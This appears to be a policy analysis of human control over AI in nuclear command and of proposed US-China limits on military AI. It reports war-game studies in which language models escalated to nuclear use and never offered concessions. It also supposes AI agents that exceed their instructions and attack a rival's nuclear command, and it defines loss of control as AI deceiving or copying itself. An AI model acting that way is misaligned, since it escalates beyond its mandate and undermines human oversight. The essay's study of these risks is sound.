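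One recent case suggests that human involvement alone offers little protection. In the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran, a false intelligence report written by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China, according to War on the Rocks. People presumably read the report and considered how to respond, so they were involved throughout. The danger was that they might believe it. If they had ordered an attack, that would still have satisfied Bessent's rule.

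"Autonomous" has an established meaning for weapons, but Bessent applied the word to "actions", and a large operation involves thousands of steps. AI might choose every supply convoy's route and every missile's target while a general decides only when to begin. If an action is autonomous only when no person takes part, almost nothing qualifies, because somebody has to switch the system on. If an action is autonomous whenever a machine takes any important step alone, both armies would have to give up air defences they already use.

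All three words are easiest to apply to a nuclear launch. A launch is clearly not minor, and a system that ordered one by itself would be autonomous by any definition. But the leaders had already covered this case in Lima, where they asked for control, not just involvement. Neither government has withdrawn that sentence, and the Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026. A planner who has to choose between the two statements for nuclear weapons would do better to rely on the older one.

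## What human control over nuclear use covers and leaves out

In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. Under either wording, a computer program should not start a nuclear war by itself. Only the 2022 wording also covers critical actions before and after a leader decides, which is where nuclear forces are beginning to use AI.

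### The Lima wording and the three-power wording

Both wordings appear in the preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly attributes the narrower Lima wording to China and the United States. It attributes the wider one to France and Britain, which calls for "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions". The United States had joined France and Britain in that wider commitment, but the resolution links it only to the Lima wording.

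The three-power wording covers only "critical" actions, and each government decides which actions those are. A report of incoming missiles is obviously critical, and a weather forecast for the launch site probably is not, but governments could disagree about an estimate of whether the enemy's leader is bluffing. The word "sovereign" restricts the promise to a country's own decisions. The wording doesn't mention the act of deciding itself, presumably because the drafters thought that only a government could take a sovereign decision.

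How much the Lima wording covers depends on how "control" is interpreted. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) paraphrases it as a rule that humans would always make the final decision. On that reading, a president who approves a strike on a screen has complied, regardless of what produced the information shown there. A stricter reader could object that nobody controls a decision if the information is false or there are only ninety seconds to think. If the stricter reading is right, the Lima wording covers much of what the three powers promised. China may not accept that reading, however, because it declined the wider wording in Seoul and accepted the narrower one two months later.

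### From sensor to launch

In combat, information usually passes from a sensor through a series of people to a weapon. A US government commission on AI described this process in 2021. It expected AI to automate some of the intermediate stages and later systems to connect many sensors and weapons in a web. Daryl Kimball quotes the commission in a July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), and notes that the commission had both nuclear and conventional operations in mind.

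If a satellite picks up five bursts of heat over a rival's territory, someone or something has to judge whether they are missiles and where they are going. Planners then draw up possible responses, from waiting to a full-scale strike, and the president chooses one. A command post confirms that the order is genuine and transmits it, and crews launch the weapons. The table shows where each wording would require a person. The entries are interpretations, since neither wording lists the stages.

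| Stage | Task | Lima wording | Three-power wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pick up the heat | No person required | Probably no person required for the sensor itself |
| Warning assessment | Judge whether it is an attack | No person required | Person required |
| Options | Draw up possible responses | No person required | Person required if the list is "critical" |
| Decision | Choose a response | Person required | Person assumed |
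| Order | Authenticate and transmit the order | Unclear | Person required |
| Execution | Launch the weapons | Unclear | Person required |

The Lima wording is unclear about the last two stages because a machine could change a decision while carrying it out. Suppose the president orders a nuclear strike on one airfield, and the software that assigns missiles to targets adds a second airfield because the same radar protects both. The software would then have chosen one of the targets, even though a person decided to use nuclear weapons.

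A leader could also decide in advance to use nuclear weapons. For example, a government that fears a surprise attack on its capital might build a system that launches automatically if sensors detect nuclear explosions there and nobody answers the telephone. The government could claim that this complies with the Lima wording, because a person made the decision, perhaps years earlier, but it could hardly say the same of the three-power wording, because nobody would control the launch.

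Some governments may have a reason to want such a system. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) that found nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. If so, a nuclear power that promises human control gives up slightly more than the sceptics about Lima suppose, and a government that wanted the extra credibility would look for a loophole of this kind.

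### AI in early warning

Missile warning seems well suited to AI because it involves a lot of data and little time. Software that compares satellite and radar readings might catch a false alarm that a tired officer would miss. It might also detect a real attack sooner, giving the president a few more minutes to think. The Lima wording allows all of this, even in a warning system with no officer.

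Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS describe several ways such a system could fail. Software that does well in simulations may do badly in an actual alert, since real cases are so scarce. An enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the software ignores a particular kind of threat. Because states keep these systems isolated and secret, nobody may notice before a crisis.

Even accurate and untampered software can mislead the person who relies on it. Let a be the chance of an attack on a given day, d the chance that the software detects an attack if there is one, and f the chance that it raises a false alarm on a day without one. After an alarm, the chance that an attack is really under way is

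(d × a) / (d × a + f × (1 − a)).

Hypothetical warning software detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. In quiet times, when the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in a million, an alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when the daily chance might be one in a thousand, that figure would rise to about 91%.

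The difference comes entirely from a political judgement about how likely the rival is to attack that day, which sensors cannot provide. Suppose the software makes this judgement as well, and the president sees only "91%". If the software has overestimated that likelihood a hundredfold, the correct figure is about 9%. The president cannot see this on the screen and may order a retaliatory strike against a country that has not attacked. This would still count as human control throughout under the Lima wording. The three-power wording also calls for a person to control the assessment, and that person might have asked why the figure was so high. People misjudge their rivals too, but officers who disagree can at least make a president aware that the estimate is uncertain.

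### Advice from language models

A language model could also advise a leader on how to respond. Kimball says some advocates of AI want automation to help commanders, including the president, make nuclear decisions. Whether this is dangerous depends on how good the advice is and how readily people follow it.

Researchers have tested the quality of language models' advice mainly by putting the models into simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary of their results, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and changed their behaviour when the researchers described the scenario differently.

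Payne, of King's College London, ran longer games with newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described to the models in words without numbers or ranks. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

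Claude reached or passed the level for using tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. In his main text, Payne attributes both GPT-5.2 cases to simulated accidents that raised choices already close to the top of the escalation ladder, but in some footnotes he describes them as the model's own decisions. Claude threatened all-out attack in 64% of its games but never carried it out.

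No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action the models took, a return to the starting position, made up about 7% of all choices. Nuclear moves seldom worked as threats, since opponents reduced their aggression after only a quarter of them.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. In the nine games without one, it was so restrained that it lost every match against another model, and it reached the level for tactical nuclear use in only 17% of these games. In the 12 games with a deadline, it reached that level every time it played and won three quarters of its matches. The median of its most aggressive moves rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out war. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one time frame may be dangerous in another, so testers should vary the time frame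 as well as the scenario.

This matters for human control because real nuclear decisions have deadlines. If officials test an AI adviser without a deadline and find it cautious, they may still learn little about the advice it would give a president with ten minutes left. The adviser's tone may not warn the president either. In one game, GPT-5.2 proposed several tactical nuclear strikes and called them a "controlled but decisive matching move". In another, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then made a strategic nuclear threat in the same turn.

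Payne ran only 21 games, and because the deadlines were part of the scenarios, he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. Each game had a winner, which probably encouraged boldness, and the models played characters, one of whom had a reputation for unpredictability. No human teams played the same games, so nobody knows how much less aggressive people would have been. The models also played leaders rather than advisers. A model that a general asks for a balanced list of options might well include concessions it would not choose for itself, especially if the general asks for them. Newer models may also behave differently. The experiment gives good reason not to assume that a language model will be cautious, but its percentages are poor predictions of what a model used as an adviser would recommend.

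It is harder to establish how readily people would follow the advice, since nobody can run a trial with a real president and a real nuclear alert. RSIS expects automation bias to be a problem because a model's recommendations can seem more objective than a human adviser's, especially to operators under pressure. The UN General Assembly also lists automation bias among its concerns. The false intelligence report that nearly led to a clash between the United States and China in the spring of 2026 is a similar warning, though the mistake was caught in time. Leaders can also distrust machines, and a president who had seen Payne's results might ignore the software altogether.

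Advice can shape a decision even if the leader is sceptical. Suppose the software offers three options, all nuclear strikes of different sizes. A cautious president picks the smallest and believes he has shown restraint. If an adviser had added a fourth option, to wait for confirmation from a second radar, he might have taken it. The president would have full authority over the decision in both cases, and the Lima wording does not distinguish between them.

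### AI in American and Chinese nuclear forces

The United States openly uses AI in the command that runs its nuclear forces. In October 2024, the month before the Lima meeting, the head of US Strategic Command (USSTRATCOM) said that advanced AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture", according to the Arms Control Association. His successor went further in March 2026, calling AI and machine learning "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help analyse and interpret vast streams of data.

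These remarks are compatible with the Lima wording, since analysing data is not deciding to use nuclear weapons. Whether they are compatible with the three-power wording depends on details the commanders did not give. If an officer checks the software's analysis of a radar signal before it reaches the president, a person still controls the action that informs the decision. An officer who sees only ten signals that the software has selected from a million has control over just those ten. The Arms Control Association is an advocacy group and chose quotations that support its concerns, but the commanders did use these words, including the strong word "integral".

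Kimball's main worry is that faster processing allows faster operations, which may leave people too little time to oversee key decisions and the plans behind them. The plans matter because a president in a hurry will probably choose from options that planners prepared long before. If AI helped write those plans in peacetime, its influence would be hard to trace by the time anyone used them.

American policy on launching nuclear weapons is firmer. The defence authorization act for the 2025 fiscal year states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. This covers the execution stage, where the Lima wording is unclear, and a later administration would find it harder to disown than a presidential statement. It does much less to ensure human control at earlier stages, because a human crew can launch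 weapons based on an assessment made by AI.

China discloses less about its own systems. Its ambassador for disarmament affairs, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 that military AI could affect strategic stability and raise the risk of miscalculation, and that weapons should remain under human control. His statement covers all weapons, which makes it broader than the Lima wording but no more specific. An American planner could not learn from it whether China uses software to assess missile warnings.

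Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described the Lima statement in February 2026 as an important point of agreement. She also saw signs that both governments were building more AI into their nuclear forces and connected systems. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites her analysis and Shen's speech. The agreement is compatible with the growing use of AI because each government has promised to keep people in charge of one stage and is free to automate the others, so neither can call it a breach when the other does so.

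The two governments also assign responsibility for AI differently. In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles it along with nuclear weapons and missiles. In the United States, the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility. A Chinese official who wanted to discuss AI in early warning would therefore know which colleagues to consult, but might have to deal with several American agencies that disagreed with each other.

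In their CNAS commentary, Stokes and Remler call for experts from the two countries to work out what human control means in practice. They acknowledge the objection that an agreement might constrain the United States more than China, given Beijing's poor record on earlier commitments such as a 2015 cybersecurity deal. They answer that the United States already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats would mostly be explaining rules that American forces follow. This answer is stronger for the decision to launch than for early warning, where American commanders may not want any agreed rule.

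There may be more time for such talks than the speed of AI development suggests. Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the pace of AI matters less than how quickly armed forces can absorb it into their training and routines. They absorb it slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years. The centre also observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons on their own, but have not formally committed to renouncing them. If AI changes nuclear forces mainly through how organisations use it, as the centre believes, experts would have to discuss staff procedures and training as well as software.

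### Votes at the United Nations

Mexico proposed the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

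The resolution goes further than either earlier wording. The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The demand applies to whole systems, so it would cover the satellite that detects the heat of a launch as well as the officer who assesses it. The Assembly also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily tell other countries how they implement this, "without prejudice to national security".

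Britain and France voted against a text that cites their own policy. RSIS reports that they and the United States objected that the resolution did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. The complaint is accurate, since the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification, and treats AI in nuclear command as a source of danger. A government that hopes AI will reduce false alarms could reasonably object to this, but it could have stated its objection and abstained, as China did for similar reasons.

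Russia argued that the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly took it up. Pakistan thought the resolution did not account for risks from AI outside nuclear command, or for differences in how nuclear-armed states run their command systems and how much they disclose about them. Pakistan's point about disclosure matters for any agreement between rivals, because a government that publishes how people supervise its early-warning system also shows an enemy where to attack it.

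Mennesson and Harjani think that the nuclear-armed states wanted to prevent the resolution, though non-binding, from creating expectations about their behaviour. This may be partly true, but these states do not necessarily reject human control. Four of the nine, the United States, Britain, France and China, have endorsed it in writing. The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI* reports that India's delegate told the Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026 that his country accepts the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". That is almost exactly the Lima wording. The votes suggest that several nuclear-armed states accept a rule about the decision but resist one about the systems that lead to it.

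The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session, so these states will have to keep explaining their positions. RSIS considers this the resolution's main achievement. Mennesson and Harjani do not expect the Assembly to impose limits on nuclear-armed states, but hope that regular debate will gradually settle what counts as control and oversight.

The three Western powers presented their joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Perry World House reports that the next review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed outcome document, even after its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Treaty members therefore have no agreed text from that conference on AI in nuclear command.

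### Attacks on the other side's nuclear command

The Lima wording, the three-power wording and the UN resolution all concern what a country does with its own nuclear weapons. None of them covers a non-nuclear attack on another country's nuclear command. If an American AI agent entered the Chinese early-warning network and disabled part of it without any human instruction, nobody would have decided to use nuclear weapons, and the agent would have neither informed nor executed an American decision to use them. The UN resolution comes closest to covering this case, since the Assembly worries that AI systems in nuclear command are open to "exploitation or intrusion". But it treats intrusion as a weakness for the system's owner to guard against and does not ask other states to refrain from it.

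The most dangerous case for China could be American software that disables its early-warning network. China could not tell whether the cause was an accident, a spy or the start of a nuclear attack. American and Chinese experts cited by The Straits Times say leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. If the software fed false data into the network instead of disabling it, Chinese officers might make every decision themselves and still be reacting to an attack that did not exist. The United States could truthfully say it had kept human control over its own nuclear weapons, even though its software had made human control in China nearly worthless.

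Conventional weapons raise the same problem. The 2021 commission expected AI to make finding and hitting military targets faster and more efficient, and those targets could include radars, command posts and missile launchers. The American nuclear commander who praised AI in October 2024 also mentioned its potential "for more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". A Chinese planner could read this as a plan to destroy China's nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons, and the promise made in Lima would not apply to such an attack. The planner might be wrong about American intentions, but Hendrycks and Khoja list the loss of nuclear deterrence among the reasons a state might sabotage a rival's AI projects.

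Sabotage under MAIM could also damage nuclear command by accident. If the programs that Strategic Command calls integral to its mission ran in the same data centre as a company's most advanced research, a rival that disabled the building to stop an intelligence recursion would also disable part of America's nuclear command. American officials would then have to decide, quickly and perhaps with less information than usual, whether the attacker had meant to hit the research or nuclear command.

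The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent describes it, might cover some of these attacks, since a deliberate strike on nuclear command would surely be a "major military action" that AI should not start on its own. It is less clear whether it would cover an intrusion by an agent that exceeded its instructions, and China has not confirmed his account. The American and Chinese experts want an explicit limit to close this gap and others.

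## Proposals by American and Chinese experts for explicit limits

These experts take part in a Track II dialogue, a series of unofficial talks between specialists from two countries whose results may reach their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run it since October 2019. One of the organisers' aims is to find where the two countries could agree on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Members of both teams have proposed limits more explicit than any their governments have accepted, and one Chinese member has also suggested military uses that could run without constant human control.

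### How the dialogue works

Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks when he worked at Brookings, feared that two powers building up military AI without speaking to each other could end up in a war that neither wanted. He recalled this in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion among participants. The teams published nothing for the first few years. They met in neutral countries, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, as Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

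Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI can fail, which Meserole considers some of the dialogue's most useful work. A government that thinks its rival is unaware of the dangers expects the rival to skip safety checks, and may skip its own to keep up.

The teams also play war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote her scenarios so that players could not tell whether the accident was American or Chinese. The two delegations later played on mixed teams. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity expert, recalled that almost everyone wanted to keep a human in the loop. This is encouraging but unsurprising, since both countries would want to avoid such accidents.

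### The dialogue's part in the Lima statement

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, leads the American team. In January 2025 he said that the two teams had agreed on the aim of keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions and were proud to see Biden and Xi endorse it in Lima. Kahl did not say that the presidents got the idea from the dialogue, but Andrew Forrest, founder of the Minderoo Foundation, said at the same event that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

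Forrest's version does not fit the dates well. The experts published their first glossaries in August 2024, when officials had already been negotiating the Lima sentence for months. In September, China declined to sign the Seoul text, which included a nuclear clause. Washington had accepted the principle in 2022, so it did not need to learn it from academics.

It is plausible that the dialogue had a more modest influence. In April 2024, Kahl and his colleague Ryan Hass published some of its areas of agreement to help officials from the two countries prepare for their meeting in Geneva the next month. The Chinese organisers also claimed "significant consensus" that April in Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). American officials may have concluded that Beijing would accept a sentence its own experts already supported.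 Qi's *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* (2026) says that Track II talks have had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example. Most of these claims come from participants or their funder, and no official who negotiated the Lima sentence seems to have confirmed them.

### Two glossaries instead of one

The five official nuclear powers published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of work, and the Chinese team hoped to do something similar for AI. In September 2023, the experts were discussing 25 entries that both sides had listed and still planned a joint text, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023), but each team eventually wrote its own glossary. They did the same for AI risks in February 2025, when they proposed 20 terms and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's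 *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

Brookings (2024) explains that the parallel glossaries were meant to help each side understand the other's terms precisely. Dong Ting of Tsinghua, who joined the terminology group in 2023, said that its discussions of "meaningful human control" sought both a common definition and an understanding of how each country's technical traditions and security culture shaped its views. This approach is sensible for research, but it does not give governments a definition they could sign.

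The American experts' definition of meaningful human control has three requirements. People must make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Engineers must have designed and tested the weapon, and operators must have trained, so that people can control it effectively. The experts took this definition from a primer co-written by Michael Horowitz, who later wrote the Political Declaration.

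If both governments applied this definition to the Lima sentence, the sentence would cover much more than the final order, because a president who trusted an unexplained warning would hardly have made an informed decision. But the definition concerns weapons, and it is debatable whether software that blinds a radar is a weapon. The American experts also say their definitions are unofficial, and their government rejects the phrase itself.

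The two teams also define "loss of control" differently. The Americans use it to mean that people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, perhaps because the system deceives them, improves itself or copies itself. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) notes that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term as applied to AI, so the Chinese experts start from the ordinary meaning of control. They distinguish between a machine failing to follow set rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to operate and manage it.

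If a faulty sensor sent a Chinese drone off course and the operator steered it back, the incident could count as a loss of control under the Chinese definition, because the drone did not follow its instructions. It would not count under the American definition, because the operator could still direct the drone. China might therefore use a hotline for "loss of control" incidents to report events that Americans considered routine faults, and Chinese officers might wonder why the Americans reported so few.

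The Chinese and American experts define even the word "control" differently. The Chinese experts say that controlling a thing requires assessing it accurately and being able to correct what it does. The American experts follow US military doctrine, in which command is the authority to give orders and control is the act of giving direction. A system can carry out control in this sense on a commander's behalf. An officer who signs an order based on a warning he cannot evaluate has command in the American sense, but arguably not control in the Chinese sense.

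### Which risks to limit first

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, one of the American participants, proposes a method for deciding what to govern. She divides a crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. The crisis begins with a technical failure, or with a government using military AI provocatively. The AI then does something harmful, and the injured country responds, perhaps with AI systems that may also fail.

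Governments cannot limit every possible cause of a crisis at once, so Sisson offers three ways to rank them. Governments can multiply the probability of a crisis by its seriousness, count the foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system causes one, or start with the systems closest to military use. They can also give extra weight to harm to civilians.

The first method depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose drone collisions have a 10% chance of causing a crisis in a year, and such a crisis would kill 50 people. The expected loss is 5 lives. A nuclear war started by faulty warning software might kill 10 million. If the annual probability of such a war is one in 100,000, the expected loss is 100 lives and the warning software comes first. If it is one in 10 million, the expected loss is 1 life and the drones come first. These figures are invented, but a negotiator could not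 show that either probability of nuclear war was wrong.

The other two methods would probably favour drones, which are already in service and can go wrong in many ways. Sisson sees no reason to think any one method works best. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, would start with technologies close to deployment but keep watching the rest, because an immature technology can suddenly come into use. He and two other participants also wanted more technical and political detail. Sisson replies that she simplified deliberately so that people would debate concepts and values instead of exchanging anecdotes. Governments could use her method to choose which subject to discuss first, but they would still have to decide what to forbid.

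### Red lines and permitted uses

Two of the Chinese replies to Sisson call for red lines but mean different things by the term. Xiao Qian (2025), the deputy director of CISS, wants each country to state which areas are too sensitive for cooperation and then stop expanding them. The request reflects a familiar Chinese complaint about American technology controls. Such red lines would clarify what scientists could safely discuss with foreign colleagues, but would not forbid any military use of AI.

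Sun wants the United States, China and other powers to agree on categories of military AI that are "strictly off limits", much like a taboo. He does not list these categories, but he sorts some uses by how closely people must supervise them. In nuclear command, and in identifying targets for lethal attack, a person must either approve each action or watch and be able to intervene. Some logistics and surveillance systems could gradually operate without such supervision, if they are reliable and people can trace their actions afterwards.

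This is the closest anyone in the dialogue comes to a list of permitted uses. The case for including logistics is persuasive, but including surveillance is harder to justify. Sun would treat surveillance leniently because it does not directly kill anyone, whereas Qi warns that AI reconnaissance could help the stronger side find and strike the other's nuclear forces. China might consider a satellite network that tracks its mobile missile launchers more threatening than any armed drone.

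Sun also insists that human control must be demonstrable, because human approval is often only a formality. In June 2026 he said that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command was unrealistic and that both countries should consider AI's benefits. He would divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into stages, identify specific risks in each, and negotiate red lines based on those risks. He would also extend the Lima principle to other strategic systems that deter attack, but leaves Track II experts to decide which ones.

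Kahl proposes more specific pledges. The two countries would promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3 or to fake official communications. When their forces met in peacetime, for example when fighters intercepted a patrol aircraft, a person would have to authorise any use of weapons. Each side would notify the other before exercises with drone swarms.

In September 2026, after Trump and Xi had agreed to restart official talks on AI, Xiao returned to the subject in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao (2026) suggests protected categories of infrastructure and voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. In trade and investment policy, a negative list sets out what is closed, and everything else is open. If Xiao's lists worked this way, any activity not listed would be permitted. The official texts all leave open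 whether unlisted uses are permitted. But she introduces the lists mainly as a way to stop criminals and terrorists, and does not say how far they would bind governments.

### The September 2026 papers

That same month, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University, set out proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to The Straits Times, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

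Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command. He would also protect sectors such as energy, finance and healthcare, and set up a military hotline for AI incidents. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the same term to justify different degrees of autonomy.

*China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021), a study by American and Chinese specialists, examined the danger hackers pose to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) before today's AI agents existed. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once headed the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense (2025) that automated attacks on NC3 by AI agents should top the agenda in talks between nuclear states.

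Sisson's proposal is weaker than Kahl's because it would let an American president order an AI-enabled attack on China's early-warning network. Kahl's pledge would rule out using AI in such an attack but would still allow human hackers to carry it out. Neither proposal would ban all attacks on nuclear command.

The scope of these limits would also depend on what counts as starting an attack. Suppose an American officer orders an AI agent to disable a Chinese air-defence network. The agent discovers that the network shares a server with the missile-warning system and disables both. A person started the operation, but nobody chose to attack nuclear command. Jiang's ban on autonomous attacks seems to cover this case, but Sisson's rule covers it only if each new target counts as a new attack.

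| Use of AI | Status | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone to use nuclear weapons | Forbidden | Jiang |
| Attacking NC3 without a human decision | Forbidden | Sisson, Jiang |
| Interfering with NC3 in any way | Forbidden | Kahl |
| Faking official communications | Forbidden | Kahl |
| Attacking energy, finance or healthcare | Restricted; extent unclear | Jiang |
| Cyberattacks on NC3 or strategic infrastructure | Conditional: a human starts them | Sisson |
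| Using weapons in peacetime encounters | Conditional: a human authorises them | Kahl |
| Identifying targets for lethal attack | Conditional: a human approves or supervises | Sun |
| Some logistics and surveillance | Conditional: reliable and traceable | Sun |
| Fully autonomous AI research | Unmentioned | |
| Training very large AI models | Unmentioned | |

The last two rows may reflect a disagreement within the dialogue. In January 2025 Lu said he did not expect current methods to lead to artificial general intelligence, and Dong thought many in China doubted that large language models were the only path to it. Members would have struggled to write a joint limit on research that some of them did not consider dangerous. Xiao reports that the heads of the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Z.ai now discuss artificial general intelligence publicly, so the subject may be easier to raise in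 future rounds.

Some of the proposals would affect sabotage under MAIM. If a leading data centre counts as strategically important infrastructure, Sisson's rule would let a government attack it with AI as long as a person gave the order. Jiang's protection for energy might stop that government from using AI to cut off the data centre's electricity.

### Objections and replies

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The official incident channel, announced later in September, resembles Jiang's hotline, but he wanted one between the two militaries. Nothing indicates that officials took the idea from him. Xiao considers the main obstacles political rather than technical and would like both governments to avoid new sanctions just before they meet. Trump and Xi still discussed AI in Shenzhen just after Washington had tightened its chip controls, which suggests that talks can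 take place without a better atmosphere, though written limits may require one.

Many officials also fear that restraint would help the other side. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. Kahl adds that compliance would be difficult to check. The same AI software may run on civilian and military networks, and an observer can rarely tell whether a drone or satellite uses AI. Inspections thorough enough to find out might expose military secrets. He proposes starting with "no-regrets" measures, such as adopting a common classification of incidents or exchanging testing principles but not code.

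This answer works for the measures he names, which carry little risk even if the other side cheats, but the limits on cyberattacks could carry more. Jiang describes defensive AI that responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack. If the United States made its systems wait for human approval and China did not, American networks might suffer damage during the wait. Schneider pointed out in 2025 that the United States had published its policies on military AI while her team was still waiting for comparable Chinese ones. Qi replies, in effect, that China has issued a position paper on military AI whose principles are close in spirit to the American ones. But an American commander could not learn from a statement of principles whether Chinese defences wait for human approval.

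A hotline may also be too slow for a decision that leaders must make in minutes. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University recalls that Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days.

Qi has the most practical reply, which is to narrow the channel's purpose to establishing whether an anomaly is real, faked or spreading, and to leave blame for later. Officials would fill in a short template with the time, the sector affected, any signs of faking, the steps taken to contain it, and their preliminary confidence about who was responsible. If the leadership had approved the template in advance, a duty officer could send most of this without waiting for a political decision. The exception is the line about responsibility, which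 a Chinese officer would probably leave blank even though an American president with ten minutes to decide would want that answer most.

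## Two earlier agreements that separated allowed from forbidden activity

Neither government has tried the experts' proposals, so the best evidence on such limits comes from older agreements whose results are known. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise was political, like the later promises on AI, and it did not cover ordinary spying. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, between the United States and the Soviet Union, was legally binding and set out in detail which defences against nuclear missiles each country could build.

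### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit, Obama announced the promise that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, for commercial advantage (Obama, 2015).

This named limit depends on the thief's purpose. If Chinese hackers copy the plans of an American fighter jet so that their air force can learn its weaknesses, the promise does not cover them, because they are spying on a rival's military. If they copy the plans of an airliner and give them to a Chinese manufacturer, they break the promise. They could use the same tools for both thefts, and even break into the same company.

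Neither leader said that spying on governments and armies was acceptable, but people in the field took their silence to mean that it was. *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report published by Fortune, describes information about government and military people and projects as still "fair game" under the accord. This suited Washington, because Obama said in the same announcement that the United States did not spy for commercial gain. By his account, the promise required no change in American practice, and American agencies could continue their other spying. Edward Snowden had exposed much of that spying in 2013, and according to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American network security company FireEye, his leaks complicated any American attempt to rebuke China. Separating the two kinds of spying allowed American officials to condemn commercial spying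 without having to defend security spying.

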